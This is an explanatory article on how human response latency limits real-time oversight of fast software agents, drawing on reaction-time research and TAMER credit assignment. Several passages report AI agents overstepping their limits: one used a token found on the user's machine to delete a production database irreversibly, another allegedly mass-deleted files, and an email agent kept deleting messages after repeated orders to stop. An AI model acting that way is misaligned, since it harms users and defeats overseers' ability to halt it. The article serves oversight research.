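# Human reaction time as a limit on overseeing fast agents in real time

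## Why response time matters when an agent acts quickly

Human oversight in real time means a person watches an automated system while it works and can correct or stop it. The person always responds some time after the behaviour that prompted the response. This delay hardly matters with a slow machine, but when a machine acts ten times a second, or can delete a database with a single command, the correction may apply to the wrong action or come after the damage is done. The problem is familiar from robot training, remote control of vehicles, driving automation and automated trading. It now also affects software agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf.

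### Agents, actions and credit

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a score. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) calls the program the "agent" and whatever it interacts with the "environment". The state is the environment's situation at a given moment, such as the position and speed of a car or the contents of a file system. An action is something the agent does that changes the state. After an action, the agent may receive a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase the expected total reward.

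Credit assignment means working out which past action a reward belongs to. A chess program that loses on move 60 may have made the fatal mistake on move 22, but the final score doesn't identify that move. Human feedback poses a similar problem. When someone presses a key to signal "bad", the program has to work out which of its actions the signal refers to. A signal that behaviour was good or bad is called evaluative feedback. An intervention is more forceful because the person stops the agent, overrides it or takes control.

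### Four quantities

Four quantities describe the timing of either kind of response:

- Response latency, L, is the time from an agent's action to the moment a person's response to it reaches the system.
- The action interval, Δ, is the time between one action of the agent and the next.
- The lag in actions, k, is how many further actions the agent begins during the response latency. It equals L divided by Δ, rounded down.
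- Time to harm, H, is the time from an action to the point where nobody can prevent its damage any longer.

L and H are clock times, and k is a count. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) points out that a real-world delay need not line up with an agent's steps, so both kinds of measure are needed.

Response latency includes the time a person takes to notice the action, judge whether it was acceptable, decide what to do, and move a hand or speak, plus the time the signal takes to reach the machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop with much the same stages: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Keeping the parts separate helps because they need different remedies. A faster network shortens only transmission. A clearer display may shorten noticing, but it will not do much for someone who cannot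 tell whether a database command is safe.

Suppose the response time L is 0.8 seconds, with an invented split of 0.2 seconds for noticing, 0.25 for judging, 0.1 for deciding, 0.15 for moving and 0.1 for transmission. The agent acts every 0.1 seconds and does something wrong at time zero. Its eighth further action begins at 0.8 seconds, just as the response arrives, so k, the number of further actions begun by then, is 8. Eliminating the transmission delay would reduce k to 7. For the response to arrive before any further action begins, the agent would have to leave more than 0.8 seconds between actions.

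### Feedback on the wrong action

The first of the two failures is misattribution, in which the learning program applies feedback to a later action than the one the person meant. If the program in the worked case assigns every key press to the latest action, it will penalise the seventh or eighth action after the mistake. That action may have been harmless, or it may have been the agent's recovery from the mistake, in which case the penalty trains the agent not to recover.

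In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) tested TAMER, a method for training an agent purely from a person's approval and disapproval, on a slow task and a fast one. Trainers watched a screen and pressed one of two keys. In Tetris, where an action was the final placement of a falling piece, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could easily judge single placements. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to label single actions.

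For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that a key press came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the behaviour it was about. At 150 milliseconds per action, that is a delay of 1 to 4 actions, so the program spread each key press across several recent actions. In Tetris, the same assumed delay amounts to zero actions. Knox and Stone thought that people could label individual actions that came several seconds apart but not several per second, though they had not measured where the threshold lies.

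In Mountain Car, misattribution also occurs without any lateness. A misplaced key press can slow learning or teach the car a worse policy. But the car is simulated and each attempt starts afresh, so there is no damage to prevent and therefore no H to miss.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later study of TAMER, attributes the agent's uncertainty about which behaviour feedback refers to partly to the time a teacher needs to assess the behaviour, and partly to the time needed to deliver the feedback. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) add in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that the person may be judging one state or a whole sequence of them. This ambiguity would remain even if people responded instantly.

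### A stop that comes after the damage

Lateness is the second failure. The person responds to the right action, but too late to matter. Machines also take time to stop, whether because a car has to brake or because a program finishes the command it has begun. If S is that stopping time, a stop prevents the harm only when

L + S ≤ H.

Suppose a person takes 0.8 seconds to signal a stop, the agent takes another 0.5 seconds to halt, and its action becomes irreversible at 1.2 seconds. The signal arrives 0.4 seconds before that point, but the agent halts 0.1 seconds after it, too late to prevent the harm.

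Process engineers have made this comparison for decades. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, uses the definition in the safety standard IEC 61508-2, which is the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. This is H, measured from the failure. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* covers the time from an alarm to the moment when someone must act. Despite its name, it measures the time available to the operator rather than the time the operator takes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has had the question on record since 1978. Some reactors then relied on operators to switch over the emergency cooling system by hand after a pipe break, before a storage tank of borated water ran dry, and the time available depended on the size of the break. The NRC set out to develop a time criterion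 for such actions and to consider whether to require automatic equipment to perform them instead.

A case from April 2026 shows that a response can come too late even when it is clear which action caused the harm. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports the founder's estimate that this took about nine seconds. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company, Railway, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion request to Railway's API. The API carried out the request immediately, with no way to undo it, although customers who deleted the same data through Railway's web dashboard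 had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

Abdelwahab prints the exact command, so nobody had to work out which action to blame. But H was close to zero, so no human could have satisfied the inequality. Railway later recovered the data, so the harm that no stop could have prevented was the disruption, which the founder described as lasting 30 hours. Railway's remedy changed H without changing L, since deletions through the programming interface now also stay reversible for 48 hours.

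Damage often builds up gradually, and a late stop can then still prevent some of it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a developer's files at the rate in the headline. If the pace was even, that is about 466 files a second, so the agent would delete about 370 files during a response latency of 0.8 seconds. Stopping it then would still save the files it had not yet deleted.

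Attempts to stop an agent can also fail for reasons other than latency. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted messages from Summer Yue, whose personal agent, OpenClaw, had begun to delete email from Yue's inbox. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing, at 6:01 wrote "Do not do that", and at 6:02 and 6:03 ordered it to stop again. The first minute or so looks like the ordinary time it takes to notice and judge a problem. After that, typing faster would not have helped much, because the agent kept running commands despite the messages, and Yue had to run to the computer to end it. The software had dropped Yue's original instruction to wait for permission when it condensed a conversation that had grown too long.

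A response can also arrive in time and still be wrong because the situation has changed. The clearest demonstration reverses the usual roles, with an AI agent responding slowly to a fast-changing computer screen. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested the same agent on the same tasks with the screen frozen until the agent responded, with the screen changing but still accepting actions that suited the original view, and with the screen fully live. On two tasks, success fell from 100% in the first two conditions to 0% in the live one, although the agent met the deadline. In one of these tasks, it had to click on a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second, and it clicked where the balloon had been. A person who tells a fast machine to steer left runs the same risk. Telling it to stop is safer in this respect because "stop" means much the same thing in most states.

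### Review capacity and slow consequences

People often confuse response latency with review capacity, which is how many actions a person can check per hour. Suppose an agent makes 600 file changes an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. The reviewer checks 120 and the other 480 go unread, even if the reviewer can hit a stop button in half a second. Five reviewers could check all 600, but none of them would react any faster. An operator who watches a single valve that opens once a day has ample capacity, but can't react in time if a wrong opening bursts a pipe 0.3 seconds later.

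*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists speed and decision volume as separate pressures on a reviewer. Most complaints about today's software agents concern volume at least as much as speed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who receive intermediate steps and outputs faster than they can meaningfully review them, and who approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. The two pressures interact, because a person with a long queue will probably notice an urgent item later.

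Response latency is also easily confused with the ordinary credit assignment problem of reinforcement learning, where the consequences of an action appear long afterwards. In the chess game, a spectator with faster reactions would not see the consequences of the mistake on move 22 any sooner, because the delay comes from the game itself. According to Knox and Stone, a human trainer can remove much of this difficulty by considering an action's long-term effects and judging it within a short window afterwards. Someone still has to work out which action in that window the feedback refers to, but Knox and Stone consider this much easier than tracing a reward that may come at any later time.

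Knox and Stone's argument depends on a trainer who can tell good behaviour from bad on sight. They leave for future work the tasks where behaviour is partly hidden or its results come late. Much of what software agents do is like that. A subtly wrong change to a program may look fine for weeks, and the trainer's response time is then added to the delay before the fault appears.

### When the person acts

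Whether L matters depends on when the person acts, and the usual categories of oversight do not make that clear. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight, and counts a confirmation prompt before a high-impact action as a real-time mechanism. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a radiologist correcting errors in an AI-written report to illustrate real-time oversight. But an agent waits for an answer at a confirmation prompt, whereas a moving car keeps going while the person reacts. Sorting oversight into four forms is more useful for studying latency: approval before the action, intervention during it, feedback just after it and review later.

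When an action needs prior approval, the agent stops at an approval gate and waits until a person consents. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse system that decides to reorder a product, where a person must be able to check the order and change the quantity before it goes any further. A slow answer delays the action but doesn't make it less safe, as long as the agent really does wait. The gate does require enough capacity to review requests. The approval can also become outdated if stock levels change in the meantime, as in the balloon problem.

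Whether a person can intervene during the action depends directly on how L compares with H. Herrmann describes a driver who sees a group of preschool children coming and halts an automatic parking manoeuvre until they have passed. The driver can intervene in time because a parking car is slow and can stop almost at once. With software agents, there may be no such margin for intervention. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may fail against agents whose actions are consequential and irreversible.

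L also matters for feedback given just after an action, but here the relevant comparison is with Δ. The feedback's usefulness depends on how many other actions occur before the key press arrives, and on whether the learning program can match the key press to the right action.

Later review hardly depends on L. If the log is complete, someone who reads it the next day can point to the exact entry, so a delay of hours doesn't cause misattribution. The review usually comes too late to prevent the harm and can only improve what the agent does next time. The exception is an action with a very long H. Under Railway's new rule, a customer who finds an unwanted deletion in the log the following morning still has more than a day to reverse it.

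## How long people take to notice, judge and act

How long people take to respond depends mostly on how much they have to work out first. They can press a button about a fifth of a second after a light comes on, but they need most of a minute to read a paragraph and decide whether the plan in it is safe.

### Responding to one expected signal

Simple reaction time is how long someone takes to give one prearranged response to one expected signal. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after subtracting monitor and mouse delays. The researchers also timed rapid finger tapping to estimate how long the movement itself took, and subtracting this left about 131 milliseconds for detecting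 the bull's-eye. Reaction time rose by about half a millisecond per year of age because older people moved more slowly, while detection time stayed the same.

Other large studies of this kind have reported averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues suspect that much of this variation comes from computer delays, which can add as much as 100 milliseconds to the measured time. Psychologists want to subtract that delay, but for oversight it counts as part of L.

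Even on this very easy test, which lasted about four minutes, people failed to respond to about 3% of the signals within the accepted window of 110 milliseconds to one second after the signal. If those failures occurred at random, a person would respond correctly to ten signals in a row only about three times in four.

### Choosing between responses

Things slow down when different signals call for different responses. In the early 1950s the psychologist William Hick rested each finger on a Morse key and watched ten lamps, one of which lit up every five seconds. Each lamp had its own key. The more lamps were in use, the longer the right key press took, but each added lamp cost less time than the one before. Hick's law in its usual form is

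RT = a + b log₂ n

where RT is the reaction time, n is the number of equally likely signals, a is the time that doesn't depend on the choice, and b is the time that each doubling of n adds.

In the pilot experiment in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, six young adults reached for whichever button a green light marked. Their times gave an a of about 300 milliseconds and a b of 31 milliseconds. With eight buttons, log₂ n is 3, so the predicted time is 300 + 3 × 31 = 393 milliseconds. When the participants had to reach for the button opposite the marked one, b rose to 68 milliseconds. If a stayed at 300, the predicted time for eight buttons would be 504 milliseconds.

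In *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) report that reaction time in Hick's own experiment rose by about 200 milliseconds each time the number of signals doubled, but hardly rose in tasks such as reading a digit aloud. They conclude that the law holds for simple tasks with roughly 2 to 16 equally likely signals. They also argue that it has little to do with most computer interfaces, because it describes someone who already knows which response each signal calls for, not someone searching a menu or weighing a decision. Someone with three buttons marked "allow", "pause" and "undo" spends the time working out which one is right, and the number of buttons adds almost no delay.

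The absolute values also call for some caution. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* compares two large studies that used nearly the same four-choice test but found average reaction times of 556 and 728 milliseconds. The slower group was about eight years older, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

### When two events come close together

A person who has just begun to deal with one event responds more slowly to the next. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews experiments in which two signals arrive a fraction of a second apart and each needs its own response. As the gap shrinks, the second response slows, often by a millisecond for every millisecond taken off the gap.

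The usual explanation is that people can perceive one signal while responding to another, but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose noticing a signal takes 0.15 seconds, choosing a response 0.25 and moving 0.15, for a total of 0.55 seconds. If two alarms sound together, the person notices both by 0.15 seconds and finishes choosing a response to the first at 0.40. Only then can they start choosing a response to the second, which they complete at 0.80 seconds. If the second alarm had sounded 0.25 seconds after the first, the response to it would not have been delayed.

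In choice tasks, people respond late to the second signal even when the gap between the signals is the same every time, so the delay isn't simply due to uncertainty about when the second signal will come, an explanation Pashler considers. The delay nearly disappears when the first signal needs no response. It also appears when one response is spoken and the other is made with a foot, so the hands can't be the cause.

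The effect also occurs outside these simplified tasks. Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006), in *Central interference in driving*, had 40 students follow a car in a simulator and brake when its brake lights came on. Sometimes they also had to report whether a tone or a flash had occurred once or twice. According to *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (2006), a press release on the experiment, braking was 174 milliseconds slower when the two tasks coincided than when they were 350 milliseconds apart. In that extra time, a car at 65 miles per hour travels 16 feet, and an agent that acts every 0.1 seconds takes one or two more actions.

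*The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect* (Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten, 2012) reports a similar experiment with 48 drivers. Drivers took 1,096 milliseconds to brake when another task arrived at the same moment. They braked faster as the gap between the tasks widened to 350 milliseconds, after which braking time levelled off. The bottleneck is therefore brief, but other effects of handling several tasks may last longer. In experiments described in *Multitasking*, drivers did a mixed stream of extra tasks, which affected their braking for up to 11.5 seconds. Someone watching several agents at once would probably experience both effects.

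### Expected and unexpected events

Unlike laboratory participants, drivers often don't know that a signal is coming. In *Driver Reaction Time*, Green estimates how much difference this makes. A driver who knows that braking may well be necessary takes about 0.7 seconds to get a foot onto the pedal. This rises to 1.25 seconds in response to the brake lights of the car ahead, which are common but unexpected at any given moment, and to 1.5 seconds when something suddenly crosses the road from the side. Moving the foot takes only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds in every case, so nearly all the extra time goes into perceiving, interpreting and deciding.

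*Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* gives a lower average, about 1.1 seconds, for an unexpected object. The two figures may be consistent, because Green allows a few tenths of a second less for obstacles straight ahead. Green also warns that no standard reaction time exists. Drivers usually brake faster when the situation is urgent, but a driver who could either brake or swerve into the oncoming lane may hesitate for a long time.

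After a person reacts, the machine still takes time to stop. In Green's example, a car travelling at 55 miles per hour covers 121 feet during the driver's 1.5-second reaction time, 24 feet while the brakes engage and 134 feet while it slows to a halt.

Green notes that some cues are much harder to notice than a brake light. Drivers are poor at judging how fast they are closing on the car in front, and may not realise that it has stopped until too late. A destructive command in an agent's output is similarly hard to notice because it scrolls past in the same type as the rest of the text. People watching automation also need more time to take over than drivers who are already steering, and their attention fades during a long watch.

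### Rating and reading

Some judgements have no clear starting point from which to measure reaction time. In emotion research, for example, people watch a video and continuously move a pointer to rate how calm or agitated the speaker seems. Mariooryad and Busso (2015), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, estimated the delay by shifting the ratings back in time until they best matched the speaker's behaviour. The delay was between 1 and 6 seconds, depending on the rater, the quality rated and the behaviour. A mood builds gradually, so raters presumably wait for more evidence before moving the pointer. At 150 milliseconds per action, Knox and Stone's simulated car would begin between 6 and 40 further actions during such a delay.

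People usually have to read to judge what a software agent is doing. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, or about four words per second. At that rate, a 12-word command takes 3 seconds to read and a 200-word plan takes about 50. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, enough time for an average reader to read about 36 words.

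These reading times are for ordinary prose. Program code and system logs probably take longer, and the reader still has to decide whether the action was acceptable. An agent that acts once a second starts about 50 more actions while someone reads the 200-word plan, not counting the time that person takes to choose a response and move.

### Why some responses take so long

An average response time doesn't show how slow some responses can be. In *EEG-Based Detection of Braking Intention Under Different Car Driving Conditions*, braking took 718 milliseconds on average and ranged from 452 to 1,192, so the slowest time was further from the average than the fastest. Response times are typically skewed this way because the body limits how quickly anyone can respond, but there is no limit on how long people can take if they hesitate, look away or check again. A graph of response times therefore has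 a steep left edge and a long tail on the right.

Psychologists often describe this shape with the ex-Gaussian distribution, which treats each response time as the sum of two random parts. The first follows a normal (Gaussian) bell curve with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma). The second follows an exponential distribution with mean τ (tau), in which short values are common and longer ones are increasingly rare. The overall mean is μ + τ. A larger μ moves the whole curve to the right, while a larger τ mainly stretches the tail.

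Suppose μ is 0.4 seconds, σ is 0.05 and τ is 0.2, which gives a mean of 0.6. Adding 0.1 seconds to either μ or τ raises the mean to 0.7, but about 2.6% of responses take more than 1.5 seconds with the larger τ, compared with about 0.7% with the larger μ.

Real tasks differ in the same way. Knox and Stone reproduce part of a 1984 paper by William Hockley, who compared searching a display for an item with searching a memorised list for it. When the display held more items, most of the slowing came from μ, so even the quickest responses came later. When the memorised list was longer, much of the slowing came from τ, so the slow responses became slower but the quickest hardly changed. If oversight works similarly, giving people more rules to remember could make dangerously late responses more common with little effect on their best times.

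### The race between going and stopping

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a related experiment, the stop-signal task, which measures how quickly people can cancel their own movements. An arrow appears and the participant presses the matching left or right key. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal replaces the arrow a moment later and the participant must not press the key. When the participant succeeds, there is no movement to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping takes.

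They use a race model. The arrow starts a "go" process, the stop signal starts a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first determines what the person does. The model assumes that the two run independently. If D is the delay between the arrow and the stop signal, and T is the time that stopping takes, then, as *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* gives it,

chance of failing to stop = share of go responses that finish within D + T.

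The computer lengthens D after each success and shortens it after each failure, until the person fails about half the time. At that point, D + T equals the median go time. If the median is 500 milliseconds and D has settled at 280, then T is 220. Researchers have often used the mean instead of the median, but Verbruggen and colleagues advise against this because a long tail of slow responses distorts the result. If those responses pulled the mean up to 560 milliseconds, T would wrongly come out as 280 instead of 220.

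Much the same race occurs when someone clicks through approval prompts out of habit. If a typical click again takes 500 milliseconds and cancelling it takes 220, a person who notices an alarming detail 280 milliseconds after the prompt appears will still click half the time. Waiting a second before clicking would help far more than quicker reflexes. Participants in stop-signal experiments start to wait when they expect a stop signal. Verbruggen and colleagues try to discourage this because it spoils the measurement, but it would help an overseer.

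The stopping time T should not be used in place of L, because T measures how long people take to cancel a movement, while pressing a stop button means starting one. Few mistakes by an agent are also as obvious as a stop signal. Even with an obvious signal, the stop process sometimes fails to start, and some participants press the key when the arrow and the stop signal appear together.

### The chance of responding in time

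A person watching an agent has time H − S to respond. The important measure is the share of responses that arrive within that time, which the mean response time alone does not determine.

A gamma distribution, another curve with a long right tail, makes the arithmetic easy. Knox and Stone drew one with shape 2 and scale 0.28 seconds as an example of how the delay in human feedback might vary, though they did not fit it to measurements. Its mean is 0.56 seconds, and the chance that a response arrives within t seconds is

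F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/0.28) e^(−t/0.28).

| Time available | Chance of catching one hazard | Chance of catching ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 53% | 0.2% |
| 1 s | 87% | 25% |
| 2 s | 99.4% | 94% |

Given one second per hazard, nearly twice their mean response time, the person in the table misses at least one of ten hazards about three times out of four. Someone with a slower average of 0.7 seconds who never took more than 0.9 would catch all ten. For a 95% chance of catching all ten, the person in the table would need about 2.1 seconds per hazard, nearly four times their mean.

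The last column assumes that each response is independent. Tired or distracted people tend to be slow several times in a row, which raises the chance of a perfect run of ten but also makes misses cluster. The table overestimates how often people respond in time, because about 16% of this gamma distribution lies below 0.2 seconds, which is faster than Knox and Stone think a trainer can respond. Shifting the whole curve 0.2 seconds later reduces the chance of catching ten in a row within a second from 25% to 8%. The table also leaves out hazards that the person never notices.

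### What practice, warnings and displays can shorten

Practice mostly speeds up choosing between responses. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two months of practice cut the time added by each doubling of the alternatives from 73 to 23 milliseconds. In another experiment, after more than 75,000 trials, people responded almost as quickly to 1,023 possible signals as to 31. Simple reaction time has little room to improve, and *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports no improvement when people repeated the test. Practice also doesn't reliably remove the delay caused by doing two tasks at once. Braking is about as well practised as any response, but Levy, Pashler and Boer found that a second task still slowed it. An overseer would also have trouble practising for a harmful action that comes up once a year and looks different each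 time.

A warning can turn a surprise into an expected event. By Green's figures, this could save a driver up to 0.8 seconds, almost all of it in perceiving and deciding. Moving the foot still takes about 0.2 seconds. The warning also has to arrive early enough, because having to respond to it separately may slow a person's response to the danger itself.

Better displays and controls can speed up several stages of a response. A bright, high-contrast signal is easier to detect, and people can react faster to a sound than to a light. People choose a button more quickly when it is next to the thing it controls. Green reports that drivers begin to steer 0.15 to 0.3 seconds sooner than they brake because their hands are already on the wheel. The position of a stop button therefore affects how quickly someone can press it.

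People overseeing software agents can probably save the most time by reading less. Replacing a 200-word plan with a 12-word summary saves about 47 seconds, far more than faster reflexes could, but the summary helps only if it includes the detail that would have made the person object.

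## Spreading delayed feedback over the actions it might refer to

Knox and Stone tested a method called TAMER on Tetris and Mountain Car. When an agent acts quickly, TAMER divides the feedback from each of the trainer's key presses among several recent actions. Each action's share depends on how likely it is that the trainer was responding to it.

### How TAMER learns

The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The central part of the method is a model that predicts how much feedback the trainer would give for an action a in a state s. Write this prediction as ĥ(s, a), and write h for the feedback that actually arrives, such as +1 for the "good" key and −1 for the "bad" one. When actions are slow, the program repeats four steps:

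1. Collect any feedback that has arrived since the last action.
2. If there is some, subtract the prediction for the last action from it, and adjust the model to reduce this error.
3. Observe the new state and predict the feedback for every available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for pushing the car left and 0.1 for pushing it right. The agent pushes left and the trainer presses "bad", so the error is −1 − 0.3 = −1.3. If the update closes a fifth of that gap, the prediction for pushing left falls to 0.04, and the agent will push right the next time it is in that state. Knox and Stone found that agents seldom needed to try actions at random, because the trainer could lower the prediction for an unwanted action until another action's was higher. This doesn't work if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

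The program changes nothing when the trainer is silent, since silence could mean that the trainer is satisfied or has stopped paying attention.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a more complex method than spreading feedback over recent actions to trace rewards back to earlier ones. TAMER can do without it if, as Knox and Stone argue, the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. The program can then treat the feedback as a complete judgement of recent behaviour and learn from it as a labelled example, without predicting what will happen later.

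TAMER uses a discount factor of 0. This number, between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent values future reward relative to immediate reward, and it is usually 0.9 or higher in programs that learn from a built-in score. A later paper, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), gives a practical reason for ignoring future feedback. People tend to praise more than they criticise, so an agent that tries to collect as much praise as possible may go round in circles and never finish the task.

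*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy if the trainer's feedback is plain reward that takes no account of the future. For example, a trainer who presses "good" only when the car reaches the top of the hill would teach TAMER to value the last push, but not the earlier swings that built up momentum.

Even with a suitable trainer, the argument holds only when actions are slow. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues) reports that in Tetris, the program simply applies any feedback that arrives while it is placing one piece to the piece before. In Mountain Car, however, several actions go by before the trainer can press a key. The feedback is still a complete judgment, but the action it refers to is unclear. Slowing the simulation would help, although Knox and Stone warn that this may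 change the character of the task, and a real helicopter in flight can't be slowed this way.

### Deriving the credit

When Knox and Stone divide up the credit from a key press, they assume that the press refers to exactly one past step. They admit that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread over recent steps anyway.

Let f(x) be the delay distribution, the curve that describes how likely each delay x is. Take a step that began v seconds before the key press and ended u seconds before it. The trainer was responding to that step if the delay was between u and v, so the step's credit is

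c = ∫ᵤᵛ f(x) dx,

which is the area under the delay curve over the step's time slot. The key press must refer to some step, so the credits of all the steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone also set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, citing Hockley's response times.

For Mountain Car's assumed delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, they used a uniform distribution, which treats every delay in that range as equally likely. The range is 0.4 seconds wide, so the height of the curve is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 per second. Each step lasts 0.15 seconds. If the trainer presses the key exactly at a boundary between steps, the credits are:

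| Step | Time before the key press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

A program that blamed the latest action would pick the one step that, on these assumptions, the trainer can't have meant.

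If the key press comes 0.05 seconds into a step, the step in progress and the one before it get nothing, and the three before those get 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The published pseudocode reads the clock only once per step, when it collects the feedback, so it treats every key press as if it came at a step boundary. A program written exactly that way would overestimate the delay by up to 150 milliseconds.

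A delay curve with a long tail spreads the credit further. Under Knox and Stone's illustrative gamma distribution, with no cut-off at 0.2 seconds, the four steps in the table would get 0.10, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.15, and older steps would share the remaining 0.37. The choice of curve therefore matters, but *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, describes the best choice as largely unexplored. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still used TAMER's credit rule with a gamma curve to learn from spoken feedback, although its agent learned from recordings and did not choose its own actions.

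The rule assigns credit by timing alone, so a step in which the car lurched the wrong way gets no more credit than an uneventful step in the same time slot. The rule also cannot represent encouragement for something the agent is about to do. *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people gave such encouragement.

### From credit to an update

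TAMER represents each combination of state and action as a list of numbers called features, written φ. In Mountain Car, these features measure how close the car is to various combinations of position and speed. The predicted feedback is w · φ, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

When feedback arrives in a fast task, the program first blends the features of the recent steps in proportion to their credit:

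φ̄ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + cₙφₙ.

It then compares the feedback with the prediction for this blend, and moves the weights to reduce the difference:

error = h − w · φ̄

new w = w + α × error × φ̄.

Here α is the step size, which sets how far the weights move each time.

Suppose all the weights are zero, α is 0.1 and the trainer presses "bad", which makes the error −1. If the three credited steps have no features in common, their weights fall by 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375. The step the trainer meant receives at most 37.5% of the penalty, and two harmless steps receive the rest. But if the car was pushing the same way from nearly the same position throughout, the three steps share their features, and the shared weight falls by the full 0.1. Spreading the penalty does almost no harm when neighbouring steps are alike. They often are in Mountain Car, because the car has to swing one way for a while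 before it turns back.

A harmless step penalised for a nearby mistake can lose that penalty if the trainer later praises a stretch that includes the step but not the mistake. Over many key presses, the mistake keeps drawing criticism, while the harmless steps around it draw both criticism and praise. TAMER learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, so a harmless action that the trainer never praises keeps its undeserved penalty, and the agent may go on avoiding it.

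*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* also describes a second version of the update, "delay-weighted, aggregate reward", in which the program adds up the shares a step has received from all key presses and trains the model to predict that total. With the credits above, a single "bad" gives the three steps targets of −0.25, −0.375 and −0.375. A trainer who presses "bad" at three successive boundaries can bring one step's total to −1, so repeated presses partly make up for splitting each press across several steps.

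### What is lost when actions come faster

Suppose the agent acts every 10 milliseconds and the delay distribution stays the same. The latest twenty steps get no credit because they fall within the last 0.2 seconds before the key press. The forty steps before them share the credit equally, at 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025 each. For any uniform delay distribution of width W and action interval Δ, a step that falls wholly inside the window gets Δ/W of the credit, so halving the action interval halves each step's share.

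This dilution does the most damage when one brief action is wrong and the actions around it are right. Suppose a car steers correctly for 39 steps of 10 milliseconds and wrongly for one, and the model has one weight for correct steering and another for wrong steering. When the trainer presses "bad", the wrong steering gets 2.5% of the penalty and the correct steering gets 97.5%, 39 times as much. With 150-millisecond steps, and one wrong step among the three credited ones, the correct steering would get at most three times as much as the wrong steering. A higher learning rate wouldn't fix the problem, because it would increase the undeserved penalty by the same factor.

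The program could still separate the two kinds of steering eventually, given enough praise for stretches without the error. But each key press provides very little information about the one step that matters, so the trainer would have to press the key many more times.

A person probably couldn't see a 10-millisecond steering error. Trainers judge visible movements, and if a movement lasts half a second and uses the same action throughout, the feedback correctly applies to all forty credited steps. The trainer therefore loses detail at high action rates. The agent can learn which half-second of driving was bad, but it can hardly learn which of the fifty actions in it caused the problem.

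The loss comes almost entirely from variation in the delay rather than its average length. If a trainer always took exactly 0.455 seconds, the program could trace each key press to a single 10-millisecond step, even though dozens of other actions had begun since. A slow but regular trainer would be easier to learn from than a fast but erratic one. With a stop button, by contrast, a slow response may fail however regular it is.

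### Making the actions longer

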